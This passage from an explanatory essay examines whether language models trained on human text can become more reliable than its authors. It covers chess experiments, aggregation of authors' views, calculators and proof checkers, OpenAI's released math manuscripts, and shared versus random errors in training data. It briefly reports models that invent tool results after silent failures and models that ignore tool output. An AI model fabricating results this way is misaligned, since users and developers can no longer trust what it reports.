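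The other case has several specialists, each perfect in one field and guessing at random elsewhere. With five specialists and ten possible answers, a question in cardiology gets the correct answer 28% of the time, 20% from the cardiologist and 8% from the other four. Each wrong answer gets only 8%. The correct answer is the most common because the other four spread their guesses across all ten answers. If they all believed the same wrong answer, it would get 80%.

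### Training on weak chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with chess, where ratings measure skill. They started from about a billion human games on the website Lichess and trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

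At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. This put the 1000 model about 500 points above the strongest players in its data, and under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead should score about 95% of the points. At high temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts. No human raters or checkers took part in the training, so the gain came only from imitation and the choice of temperature.

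Zhang and colleagues then analyzed 100 games by the 1000 model to find the source of the improvement. For each move it made at low temperature, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chances of winning. The low temperature improved those chances by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the way weak players often play reasonably for a while and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the decent move is still the most common choice.

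The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its players were too alike. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes many random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one, because many players share the mistakes that remain at the 1500 level. To check this, they measured how much moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied least in the data with the 1500 limit and most in the data with the 1000 limit.

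That is suggestive, but it rests on three datasets, and positions from the middle of a game rarely recur often enough to count. A small model that plays without seeing the board may also have its own limit near 1500, whoever it learns from. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

They also tested several language models of up to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test based on Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the scores, which shows that the effect of temperature isn't limited to chess. But they didn't compare the models with the best of the people the models had learned from, so the result isn't evidence of transcendence.

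A low temperature removes errors, but Zhang and colleagues say this is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A model that imitates 1000-rated players can reach a rating of 1500 by playing their better moves more consistently, without finding any move they would never have played.

### Authors who write about what they know

The proof that plain imitation can't beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but real authors choose their subjects. Suppose a cardiologist and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test that draws equally on both fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote half of the text in each field, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 would also score 60%. But if each wrote 90% of the text in their own field and 10% in the other's, the imitator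 would score 84% ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3$) without taking a vote among their answers.

This is consistent with the imitation argument, which allows for differences between contexts. When the writers in each context are mostly specialists, a model only has to match them in that context to beat each of them overall.

Abreu and colleagues give the exact condition for two experts $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the score of expert $a$ on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ the probability that text about $x$ comes from $a$. A plain imitator can beat both experts only if

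$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

On average, authors who are more likely to answer a question correctly must also write more of the text about it. Subjects on which the ignorant write more than the experts count against the model.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this effect skill selection and distinguishes it from two others, which need different kinds of variety in the text.

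| Kind of transcendence | How the model gets ahead | What the text must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | Mistakes cancel out in a vote | Many authors with unrelated errors |
| Skill selection | The right author dominates each subject | Specialists who mostly write about their own field |
| Skill generalisation | The model combines facts that no single author has | Varied wording and many examples of facts being combined |

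Abreu and colleagues tested all three with invented facts, so that the models' earlier training could not help. They took a network of people, places and other things from Wikidata and replaced the names with fictional ones, keeping the structure. Each simulated author got a private copy with some of the facts wrong and used it to write short paragraphs, with sentences such as "The capital of Oland is Tarn". They then trained existing small models on these paragraphs and tested how the models completed sentences about the true network.

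In the test of denoising, every author knew the same proportion of facts and made random mistakes. With 100 authors who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single author.

In the selection experiment, each author knew only 1% or 10% of the network, concentrated in particular areas. The model became almost perfect with enough authors, and it did better the more strictly they kept to what they knew. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for subjects on which non-experts share a misconception. However, each author's errors seem to have been separate random substitutions, so errors cancelling out may have contributed to the high scores. How well selection works against a single popular myth has yet to be tested.

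Generalisation was much harder. A typical question asks for the mayor of the city where someone was born, when one author knows the birthplace and another knows the mayor. To make the task as easy as they could, Abreu and colleagues let authors write only true facts and included 80,000 examples in which one author knew both facts and combined them. A larger model, with a billion parameters, learned the separate facts almost perfectly but combined facts from different authors correctly only 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common mayor.

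Rewording the paragraphs of separate facts raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the combined examples made no difference. Adding more combined examples helped steadily, but authors can supply only as many as they know. Accuracy improved most, to above 60%, when the model wrote out the intermediate step, naming the city first and then the mayor. As Abreu and colleagues note, this turns the problem back into selection, because each step is a question that some author could answer. Their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of things that can't be put together from what the authors knew.

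### Pooled answers that contradict each other

Pooling works on one question at a time, and the results may not fit together. Suppose three authors rank Anna, Ben and Carla by height, tallest first:

- Author 1: Anna, Ben, Carla
- Author 2: Ben, Carla, Anna
- Author 3: Carla, Anna, Ben

Two of the three authors put Anna above Ben, two put Ben above Carla, and two put Carla above Anna. Each author is consistent, but the majority view is impossible. Philosophers call this kind of result a discursive dilemma. If author 1 is right about the heights, the majority gets two of the three comparisons right, which is better than the average author but worse than author 1.

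Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether language models have the same problem. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items and wrote short arguments about it in an artificial language. Betz and Richardson then trained a new model on each society's writings and measured how strongly it favoured one ordering of a pair of items over the other.

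Where most authors had a view on a pair and could express it, the model's confidence came close to the share of authors on each side. Where few authors had a view, its confidence could be far from that share. The models also became inconsistent, and the worst broke about one in five of the logical constraints that Betz and Richardson checked (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C). Models tended to contradict themselves more when the votes of their society were more contradictory, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that voting sentence by sentence caused the contradictions, though they leave open how much of the inconsistency in real language models has the same cause. They give the example of XLM-RoBERTa, a real model trained on text in many languages, which put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

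Betz and Richardson then had each model write short arguments from sentences it rated as probably true, and trained it on these arguments. Some ended in conclusions the model had rated as improbable, and training on those shifted its other ratings. In one group of societies, the share of broken constraints fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement.

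But consistency doesn't guarantee truth, and the simulated societies had no true ranking to check against. A model that held all three majority views about Anna, Ben and Carla could become consistent by reversing any one of them, but only one of those changes would give it the right order.

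## The case that calculators, code and proof checkers supply the missing reliability

Defenders of outside checks accept that a model trained on human text will make mistakes, but they think that programs with exact rules can do the parts of the work that have to be right, or reject wrong answers. These programs would serve the same purpose as a tape measure, which would settle the order of Anna, Ben and Carla whatever the three authors believed.

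In delegation, the model sets up a step and a program such as a calculator carries it out. In filtering, the model proposes an answer and a program such as a test suite or proof checker accepts or rejects it.

### Delegating a step to a program

Suppose a hospital has 1,241 boxes of 123 tablets, and someone asks a chatbot how many tablets that makes. Delegation works like this:

1. Software around the model tells it that a calculator is available and how to write a request.
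2. The model writes a request for 1241 × 123.
3. The software runs the calculator and adds the result, 152,643, to the text the model is working from.
4. The model writes its answer.

GPT-3 got this product wrong without help. A calculator prevents that kind of mistake, but the model still has to call it when needed, enter the right calculation and use the result. If forty of the boxes are empty and the model doesn't account for this, the calculator will multiply correctly but the answer will still be wrong.

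Suppose a model uses a calculator, so its arithmetic is always exact, and sets up each step of a problem correctly 95% of the time. If a problem has ten steps, all of which must be right, and set-up mistakes are independent, the model gets it right $0.95^{10}$ of the time, or about 60%. Without the calculator, a model that also made arithmetic mistakes on 5% of steps would get only about 36% of these problems right. The calculator helps a lot, but set-up mistakes still make about 40% of the answers wrong.

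Even computer hardware can get arithmetic wrong. John D. Cook's *An AI Odyssey, Part 1* describes a fault in Intel's Pentium chip in the 1990s that silently produced wrong results. But engineers could define exactly when the chip went wrong, which nobody can do for a language model.

### Filtering out wrong answers

Filtering works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 2,021,027 takes a search, but a single multiplication confirms that 1,009 and 2,003 are correct. A model could guess wrong hundreds of times, and the user would see only the correct pair.

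Most checkers are less perfect than multiplication. A test suite, for example, tries a program on some inputs and can miss a fault that shows up on others. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the model is right a fraction $r$ of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{r}{r + f(1-r)}$$

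Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a checker accepts all of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts the 300 right ones and 14 of the 700 wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 30% without the checker.

If a model is right only 1% of the time, the same checker passes all 10 right answers in 1,000, but also about 20 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 34% of the accepted answers are right. To reach 96% with this model, the checker could let through only about one wrong answer in 2,400. A mediocre checker therefore gives the least protection on hard questions, which are the ones people most want help with.

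Letting the model retry after a rejection lets it answer more questions. The first model has about a 31% chance of acceptance on each attempt, so ten independent attempts would produce an accepted answer 98% of the time, but that answer would still be right only 96% of the time. Retrying doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, and a mistake that gets past the checker once will get past it every time.

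A developer can also combine the two arrangements by checking each delegated step. If a checker caught every bad set-up in the ten-step problem and the model had one more independent try at each, a step would be right 99.75% of the time and the whole problem about 98% of the time. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a related result for models that write one token at a time. If a checker repairs mistakes in the text so far and never makes matters worse, it never increases the number of later mistakes that earlier ones cause, and usually reduces it. Majumdar thinks code comes close to meeting this condition, because a program can test syntax and matching brackets as the model writes. A poem doesn't, because whether a word fits may depend on lines that the model hasn't written yet.

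### How well models use their tools

Two projects from 2023 are early examples of language models delegating work to tools. Program-aided language models wrote their solutions as short programs, which an interpreter ran. Toolformer learned to insert requests to tools, such as a calculator, from examples it had generated itself. More recent experiments have examined how often models make the right request and use the result.

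Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave seven models a calculator and let them decide when to use it. One task was to multiply between two and seven numbers of up to four digits each. Another was GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 word problems that the team behind program-aided models had made by putting large numbers into school-style questions. The results for five of the open models were:

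| Model | Multiplication, correct | Word problems, correct | Word problems on which it used the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 100% | 59% | 56% |
| Gemma3-27B | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 29% | 51% | 5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0% | 2% | 97% |

Gemma's results show most clearly the limit of handing arithmetic to a calculator. It used the calculator on nearly all the word problems and multiplied perfectly when given the numbers to multiply, yet it got 44% of the word problems wrong. Most of those mistakes must have come from choosing the wrong calculation or misusing the result.

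Mistral often failed to use the calculator when it would have helped. On a third task, squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, it gave 656 more correct answers out of 1,000 when Wu and colleagues forced it to use the calculator. When it could choose, it didn't use the calculator on 305 of those 656. Llama chose to use the calculator every time, but it got every square wrong with or without it. On the easier multiplication task, having to use the calculator turned 166 of Llama's right answers into wrong ones.

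These models are fairly small, and Wu and colleagues limited their output to 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. We therefore can't infer from these results how often the best models of late 2026 set up a problem wrongly. The results do show that a model's score on pure arithmetic with a calculator poorly predicts its score on problems that contain arithmetic.

Tools that return evidence instead of an exact value can also mislead a model. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to describe 500 people, places and other things. It did well on 150 of them without help, and forcing it to search the web lowered its score on 48 of those. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same task without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. Picking the higher-scoring of its two answers each time would have given 0.94, but that requires knowing both scores in advance, so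 some of the gain is luck.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models accept a tool result they don't expect. In 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, a simulated tool returned a value that differed from the one a model was likely to have memorised. The best of the 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used the result faithfully 86% of the time. It failed to make a valid call on 12% of tasks and ignored the result on less than 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini each succeeded about 79% of the time, and also failed mostly by not calling the tool. The much older Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result on 30% of tasks.

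The figures depend on how the answers are marked. Soni marked them by majority vote among a program with fixed rules and two language models. The program alone gave Grok-4.3 only 81%, partly because it could miss correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

Ignoring a tool isn't always a mistake, either. In *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, Meijer describes a model that told the user 1 + 2 was 3 after its calculator returned 0. Meijer counts this as a failure because developers can't rely on a model that might overrule its tools at any time, but the user got the right answer. A model that always followed its tools would do better on Soni's test, but it would repeat a broken calculator's errors.

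Meijer proposes hiding the values from the model. The calculator's result gets a name, such as "@Sum", and the model writes its answer using only the name. Other software then replaces the name with the number. This prevents the model from altering the number, but also from noticing when it is absurd. The model also still has to write a sensible request. In another of Meijer's examples, a model asked to add the numbers from 10 down to 0 sent the calculator an expression with "..." in the middle.

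Some models invent a result when a tool returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates failures that the tool reports, such as a timeout, from failures where the tool reports success but returns empty or damaged data. This difference explained almost all the variation in the results, and the unreported failures were more serious. Developers can fix part of this problem without changing the model by making their tools report failures.

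A request can also be well formed and still contain the wrong number. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), watt-tool-70B, a model specialised for tool use, wrote fully correct requests 91.2% of the time. At that rate, ten independent requests would all be correct only about 40% of the time. Wrong values and values of the wrong type were common mistakes for most of the models tested. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of such tests, finds that models are fairly good at choosing a tool for a single request but get much worse when a task takes several turns. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), most models succeeded less often when they made more mistakes in tool requests, and this pattern was clearest for GPT-5. Difficult tasks may cause both the mistakes and the failures, so this doesn't show how much success would rise if the requests were perfect.

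### Pairing a model with an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks a language model can't guarantee that its answers are correct, even if it reasons at length as OpenAI's o1 does. According to *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* in Communications of the ACM, he sees more promise in an architecture he calls "LLM-Modulo", in which the model suggests a solution and a symbolic tool tests it using exact rules.

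Planning is one of the uses he has in mind. Suppose a robot has to rearrange a stack of blocks and can only lift a block with nothing on top. The model writes a list of moves, and a simulator checks them in order. If the fourth move lifts a block that is still under another, the simulator rejects the plan and can report why, and the model tries again. If each plan has ten moves and each move is right 95% of the time, about 60% of plans work. With three independent attempts, the robot gets a working plan about 94% of the time, and it never has to carry out one that breaks the rules.

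That guarantee applies only to the simulated blocks. If a real block is glued to the table and the simulation doesn't include the glue, the simulator will accept a plan that fails.

Communications of the ACM gives AlphaProof, a Google system for mathematics olympiad problems, as an example of the same design. Its developers trained a language model to write proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. When the checker rejected a proof, the model had to make another attempt, and this continued until one passed. (Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train the model, but filtering works even if the model learns nothing from them.)

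A model doesn't need a proof checker to solve olympiad problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes an experimental OpenAI model that solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language, with no tools. This is evidence against the view that a model can't reason correctly unless a program does the exact parts. But three former medallists had to mark the proofs before anyone could know they were right, and marking gets harder as the mathematics does. When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

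### Why mathematicians can trust a proof they haven't read

Someone using Lean writes a precise statement, followed by a proof. The proof may use "tactics", which are programs that look for the next steps, and a language model may write all of it. Neither the tactics nor the model has to be trustworthy, because Lean turns their work into a fully explicit proof in a simple core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by one of a short list of rules.

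An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument, but Lean will list this among the assumptions that the proof depends on. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel, the listed assumptions and the computer, and can rely less on the computer by rerunning the check on another machine. In the formula for filtering, $f$ is close to zero, so nearly every accepted proof proves its formal statement, even if the model fails a thousand times for each success.

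One small project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, accepts contributions from AI agents and relies on Lean's kernel to check them. Its developers call the kernel "the only truth oracle" and expect it to stop even an agent that is trying to corrupt their library. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, see formal proof as a way around the unreliability that limits language models in research, and test it on a large set of open problems.

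People who can't follow the mathematics can still check a formal proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. The company noze said in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that it had no standing to judge the results but could discuss how OpenAI had guaranteed them.

However, the kernel doesn't check whether a result is new, so a proof can be correct even if the claims made about earlier work are wrong. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

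### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain mistakes.

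The first withdrawals came a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding them.

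A person can miss a wrong sign that Lean's kernel would catch. This suggests that the manuscripts with Lean proofs deserve much more trust than the rest. As of late November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs that Lean hadn't checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

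The filtering formula shows why he might be right even if the model is very good. Suppose each of the 372 families answers one of the 4,000 problems, and the selection process for publication let through every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Then about 74 of the 372 results, or one in five, would be wrong. This example is hypothetical, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rate, and the company may have left out many correct but minor results. But a selection process that sounds strict can still let through many errors when thousands of attempts have failed. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model couldn't solve, which would make this easier to judge.

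Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the manuscripts had a Lean proof. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's November report adds that OpenAI had corrected further manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions, and quotes a mathematician who found some of the writing so bad that he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him.

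Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Formal checking takes time, but perhaps not too much. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures for its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

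### Proving the right statement

A proof checker's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement. But someone has to translate the mathematician's original claim into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the result matches what the mathematician meant.

In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. An author who forgets this can prove something that looks like a fact about ordinary subtraction but isn't. A theorem can also have conditions that contradict each other. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes. The contradiction is easy to see here, but a research theorem may have a dozen conditions, and a reader may have to unfold several definitions to find the conflict.

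Code has the same difficulty. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A correct specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Careless specifications can do more damage than their frequency suggests, because a wrong statement is often easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose 5% of the statements given to a model are wrong in a way that makes them trivial, and the model proves all of them. The rest are properly stated but hard, and it proves 10% of those. Out of 1,000 statements, it proves 50 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so about a third of its accepted proofs are of wrong statements, even though the kernel made no mistakes.

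Wu and colleagues' experiment measured errors in a simpler kind of translation, using word problems. Gemma could multiply perfectly with a calculator but answered 44% of the problems wrongly, mostly because of errors before or after the arithmetic. This error rate shouldn't be applied to research mathematics, where the models are stronger and the statements are harder. Estimating the rate there would require mathematicians to compare a sample of Lean statements from OpenAI's release with the claims in the manuscripts. The published reports give the share of results with Lean proofs but no such comparison.

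For the ten results in August, the model that had found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions. If it had misunderstood a problem, it could have repeated the mistake in the formal statement, and Lean would still have accepted the proof. A second model or a person could translate the claim separately, but both translators may misunderstand it in the same way.

On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, software verifies the submitted solutions, while new problems are carefully reviewed before they enter the benchmark. Proof checkers leave people with a smaller job, since reviewing a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reviewing a proof of hundreds of pages. The review still requires someone who understands the subject.

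### Questions that no program can check

Most questions that people ask a chatbot don't have a formal statement or a test suite. Communications of the ACM describes this as a limit of Kambhampati's proposal, because developers would have to adapt the outside tools to each application, and the design doesn't suit chatbots well. If checkers cover only mathematics and code, they can't make a chatbot's answer more reliable when someone asks about coughing during a heart attack.

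Majumdar classifies tasks by how verifiable their answers are. In a fully verifiable task, such as arithmetic or a formal proof, the question alone determines the answer. Majumdar calls factual questions and medical diagnosis "ideally verifiable", because the answer would be fixed if the model had all the relevant facts. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable, because the best answer depends on taste or on values that no further information would settle.

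A question can be "verifiable" in this sense even if no checker exists for it. The coughing question has a definite answer, but no program can work it out by applying fixed rules.

A program can still check parts of an answer. Suppose a chatbot cites the American Heart Association's page on cough CPR, quotes a sentence from it, and concludes that the technique is only for monitored patients. Ordinary software can confirm that the page exists and contains the quoted words, and can compare the advised interval between coughs with the one on the page. These checks would catch an invented source or a misquoted number, but not a chatbot that quoted the page accurately and then recommended coughing to someone alone at home, unless a developer had written a rule restricting the advice to monitored patients.

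Giving the model documents to work from helps less than it might seem, because the search may return the wrong passage. The answer can then match its source perfectly but describe a different condition from the one in the question.

Consistency is easier to test than truth. Even without a map, a program could detect that XLM-RoBERTa's outputs about how far north Warsaw, Berlin and Paris lie contradict one another. Given the cities' coordinates, it could also identify the false ones. Software can check that the trains in a travel plan connect and that the total cost stays within budget, but not whether the traveller will enjoy the trip.

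The benefit of these partial checks depends on which mistakes the model makes. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are wrong, and software can detect the mistake in 5 of them. Rejecting those 5 leaves 15 wrong answers out of 95, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 16%. If most of the wrong answers contained invented citations or bad arithmetic, the same software would catch many more of them. But if a model has learned a popular medical myth, its answer may have correct citations and arithmetic and so pass every check.

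## Whether human errors cancel out or are shared

Checks on arithmetic and citations can miss a popular myth, so it matters how often models learn one. If authors' mistakes are scattered, a model that gives the most common answer avoids nearly all of them, which is the pooling argument. But the most common answer is wrong when most authors make the same mistake, and the inheritance view is then right about that question. Both sides can accept Condorcet's theorem and still disagree about models, because they disagree about how common shared mistakes are.

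Suppose that on 20% of questions, 60% of authors hold the same false belief and the rest know the truth. On the other 80% of questions, each author is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The share of questions that the average author gets right is

$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.64$$

or 64%. If an unlimited number of authors vote, they are right wherever errors are independent and wrong wherever most of them share the false belief. The unlimited pool is therefore right 80% of the time and never more.

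| Authors who vote | Right where errors are independent | Right where most share a false belief | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 79% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A random pool of 31 people does slightly better than an unlimited one because it sometimes contains, by chance, a majority who know the truth. This becomes less likely as the pool grows.

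A model that copied these authors perfectly would score 64% at temperature 1 and 80% at temperature 0. But on questions about popular myths, where many authors share a false belief, lowering the temperature would reduce its score from 40% to zero, making it less accurate than an author chosen at random.

Whether a large pool is right depends almost entirely on whether a majority of its authors hold the false belief. An unlimited pool would always be right if 45% held it and always wrong if 55% did. With more than two possible answers, a false one can win with less than half the votes. Pooling can therefore succeed only on questions where the truth is the most common answer. Measuring how many such questions there are in a real corpus would require knowing the right answers and counting how often they appear in the text. The evidence so far is less direct, coming from training data that researchers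 corrupted on purpose and from mistakes that different models share.

### Random errors in the training data

Image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to name the object in a picture, provided early evidence that models can tolerate random errors. Rolnick and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers learn well even when many labels are wrong. Peng and Jin (2025) ran similar tests on several kinds of model in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*. In the harshest test, half the labels were wrong, and they trained each model for longer so that it still saw as many correct labels as before.

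On the full ImageNet collection, with 1,000 kinds of object, a classifier was 73.8% accurate after training on clean labels and 74.8% accurate after training with half the labels wrong. Peng and Jin attribute the slight rise to longer training. On a much smaller subset with 100 kinds, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9%, so tolerance of random errors also depends on having plenty of correct examples.

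Pooling labels can work because random errors are spread across many wrong labels. With 100 kinds of object and half the labels wrong at random, the correct label is still on 50% of the examples of each kind, and each wrong label is on about 0.5%. According to Peng and Jin's analysis, the labels become useless only when 99% of them are wrong, because they then have no relation to the truth. But if every mislabelled cat were called a dog, half the cats would be labelled "cat" and half "dog", so neither label would have a majority.

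Image generators did much worse. When half the training labels were wrong, a generator trained on ten kinds of object produced the requested kind 41% of the time, down from 94%. A classifier for the same ten kinds fell only from 95% to 85%. Peng and Jin think the generator suffers because a label gives it so little information. Another possible reason is that a generator samples from what it has learned, as a language model does at temperature 1, while a classifier gives its most probable answer.

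Peng and Jin trained a small version of GPT-2 after replacing half the tokens it had to predict with random ones. Its average loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. This means that the probability it typically gave the right token fell from about 5.7% to 2.8%, though Peng and Jin call the increase in loss modest. They also had to average each adjustment to the model over twelve times as much text to keep training stable.

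Noise may hurt performance partly because models learn some of it. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, found signs that models use earlier random tokens to predict later ones. Random tokens are also a poor stand-in for human mistakes. People who are wrong about the world usually write something that makes sense, and others may well write the same thing.

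### Scattered mistakes and a shared false rule

In Krestnikov's corpora, each problem appeared with one correct and one wrong solution. The 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to correct solutions when the errors were random, but only 49% when the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem. One such rule was to expand $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$, a mistake that pupils make.

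The models' own answers showed the same difference. At temperature zero, a model of this size solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rules.

The false rules had even more influence when most solutions followed them. In a corpus where 60% of the solutions did, the smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one 72% of the time. This rose to 90% of the time when 80% of the solutions followed the false rules. Random errors had much less influence, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. When each correct solution appeared alongside four random wrong ones, a model that matched the proportions in the corpus would have given the correct solution a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it about 36%.

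Two experiments had at first seemed to support Krestnikov's idea about compression, but Krestnikov has withdrawn both as evidence for it.

In one experiment, wrong solutions in the corpus followed several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. With one false rule, the correct solution beat a single wrong one in 47% of comparisons, and with two rules it did so in 79%. But the correct solution's share of the total probability was almost unchanged, at 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, because the two rules divided the wrong answers between them.

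The other experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table to the correct product. A longer table made the rule harder to compress. As the table grew, the correct solution's share in the 86-million-parameter model seemed to rise from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov compared it with only the one wrong answer in the corpus, but it stayed between 51% and 56% when the comparison included every wrong answer the table could produce.

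These failures are evidence against the compression explanation but not against pooling, which helps when wrong answers are split among different alternatives, regardless of what the model has compressed.

The shortest table was the one exception to the finding that training doesn't filter out a consistent false rule. It had a single entry, so the rule added the same number to the first multiplication in every problem. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability, and the smallest model gave it 62.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The models may have learned ordinary arithmetic from the later steps of each solution, which were correct, but this is a guess.

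Many human mistakes depend on the details of the problem, so they are neither random nor the result of one fixed rule. For example, a pupil may go wrong only when a sum involves carrying. Krestnikov imitated this kind of mistake by using the last digit of one number in the problem to choose among ten wrong answers. The models could learn this pattern, and it lowered the share of correct answers from 55% to 43%, as described earlier. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the share was about 49%. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models moved towards the wrong answers or just became less sure of the right one.

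All of this evidence comes from one researcher's small models, mostly trained on artificial mathematics. Even the advantage over random errors may depend on a model's design. One model with about 400 million parameters gave the correct solution 56.8%, while an older design of about the same size gave it 51.2%. In a test on Wikipedia text, Krestnikov made consistent substitutions in half the paragraphs, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris. The models gave the true version a higher probability only 46% to 49% of the time. These results make it unlikely that next-token prediction removes shared errors by itself, but they don't measure how many of the errors in a real corpus are shared.

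### Different models, the same mistakes

Companies train their models on overlapping text, so a mistake that many people share should show up in many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

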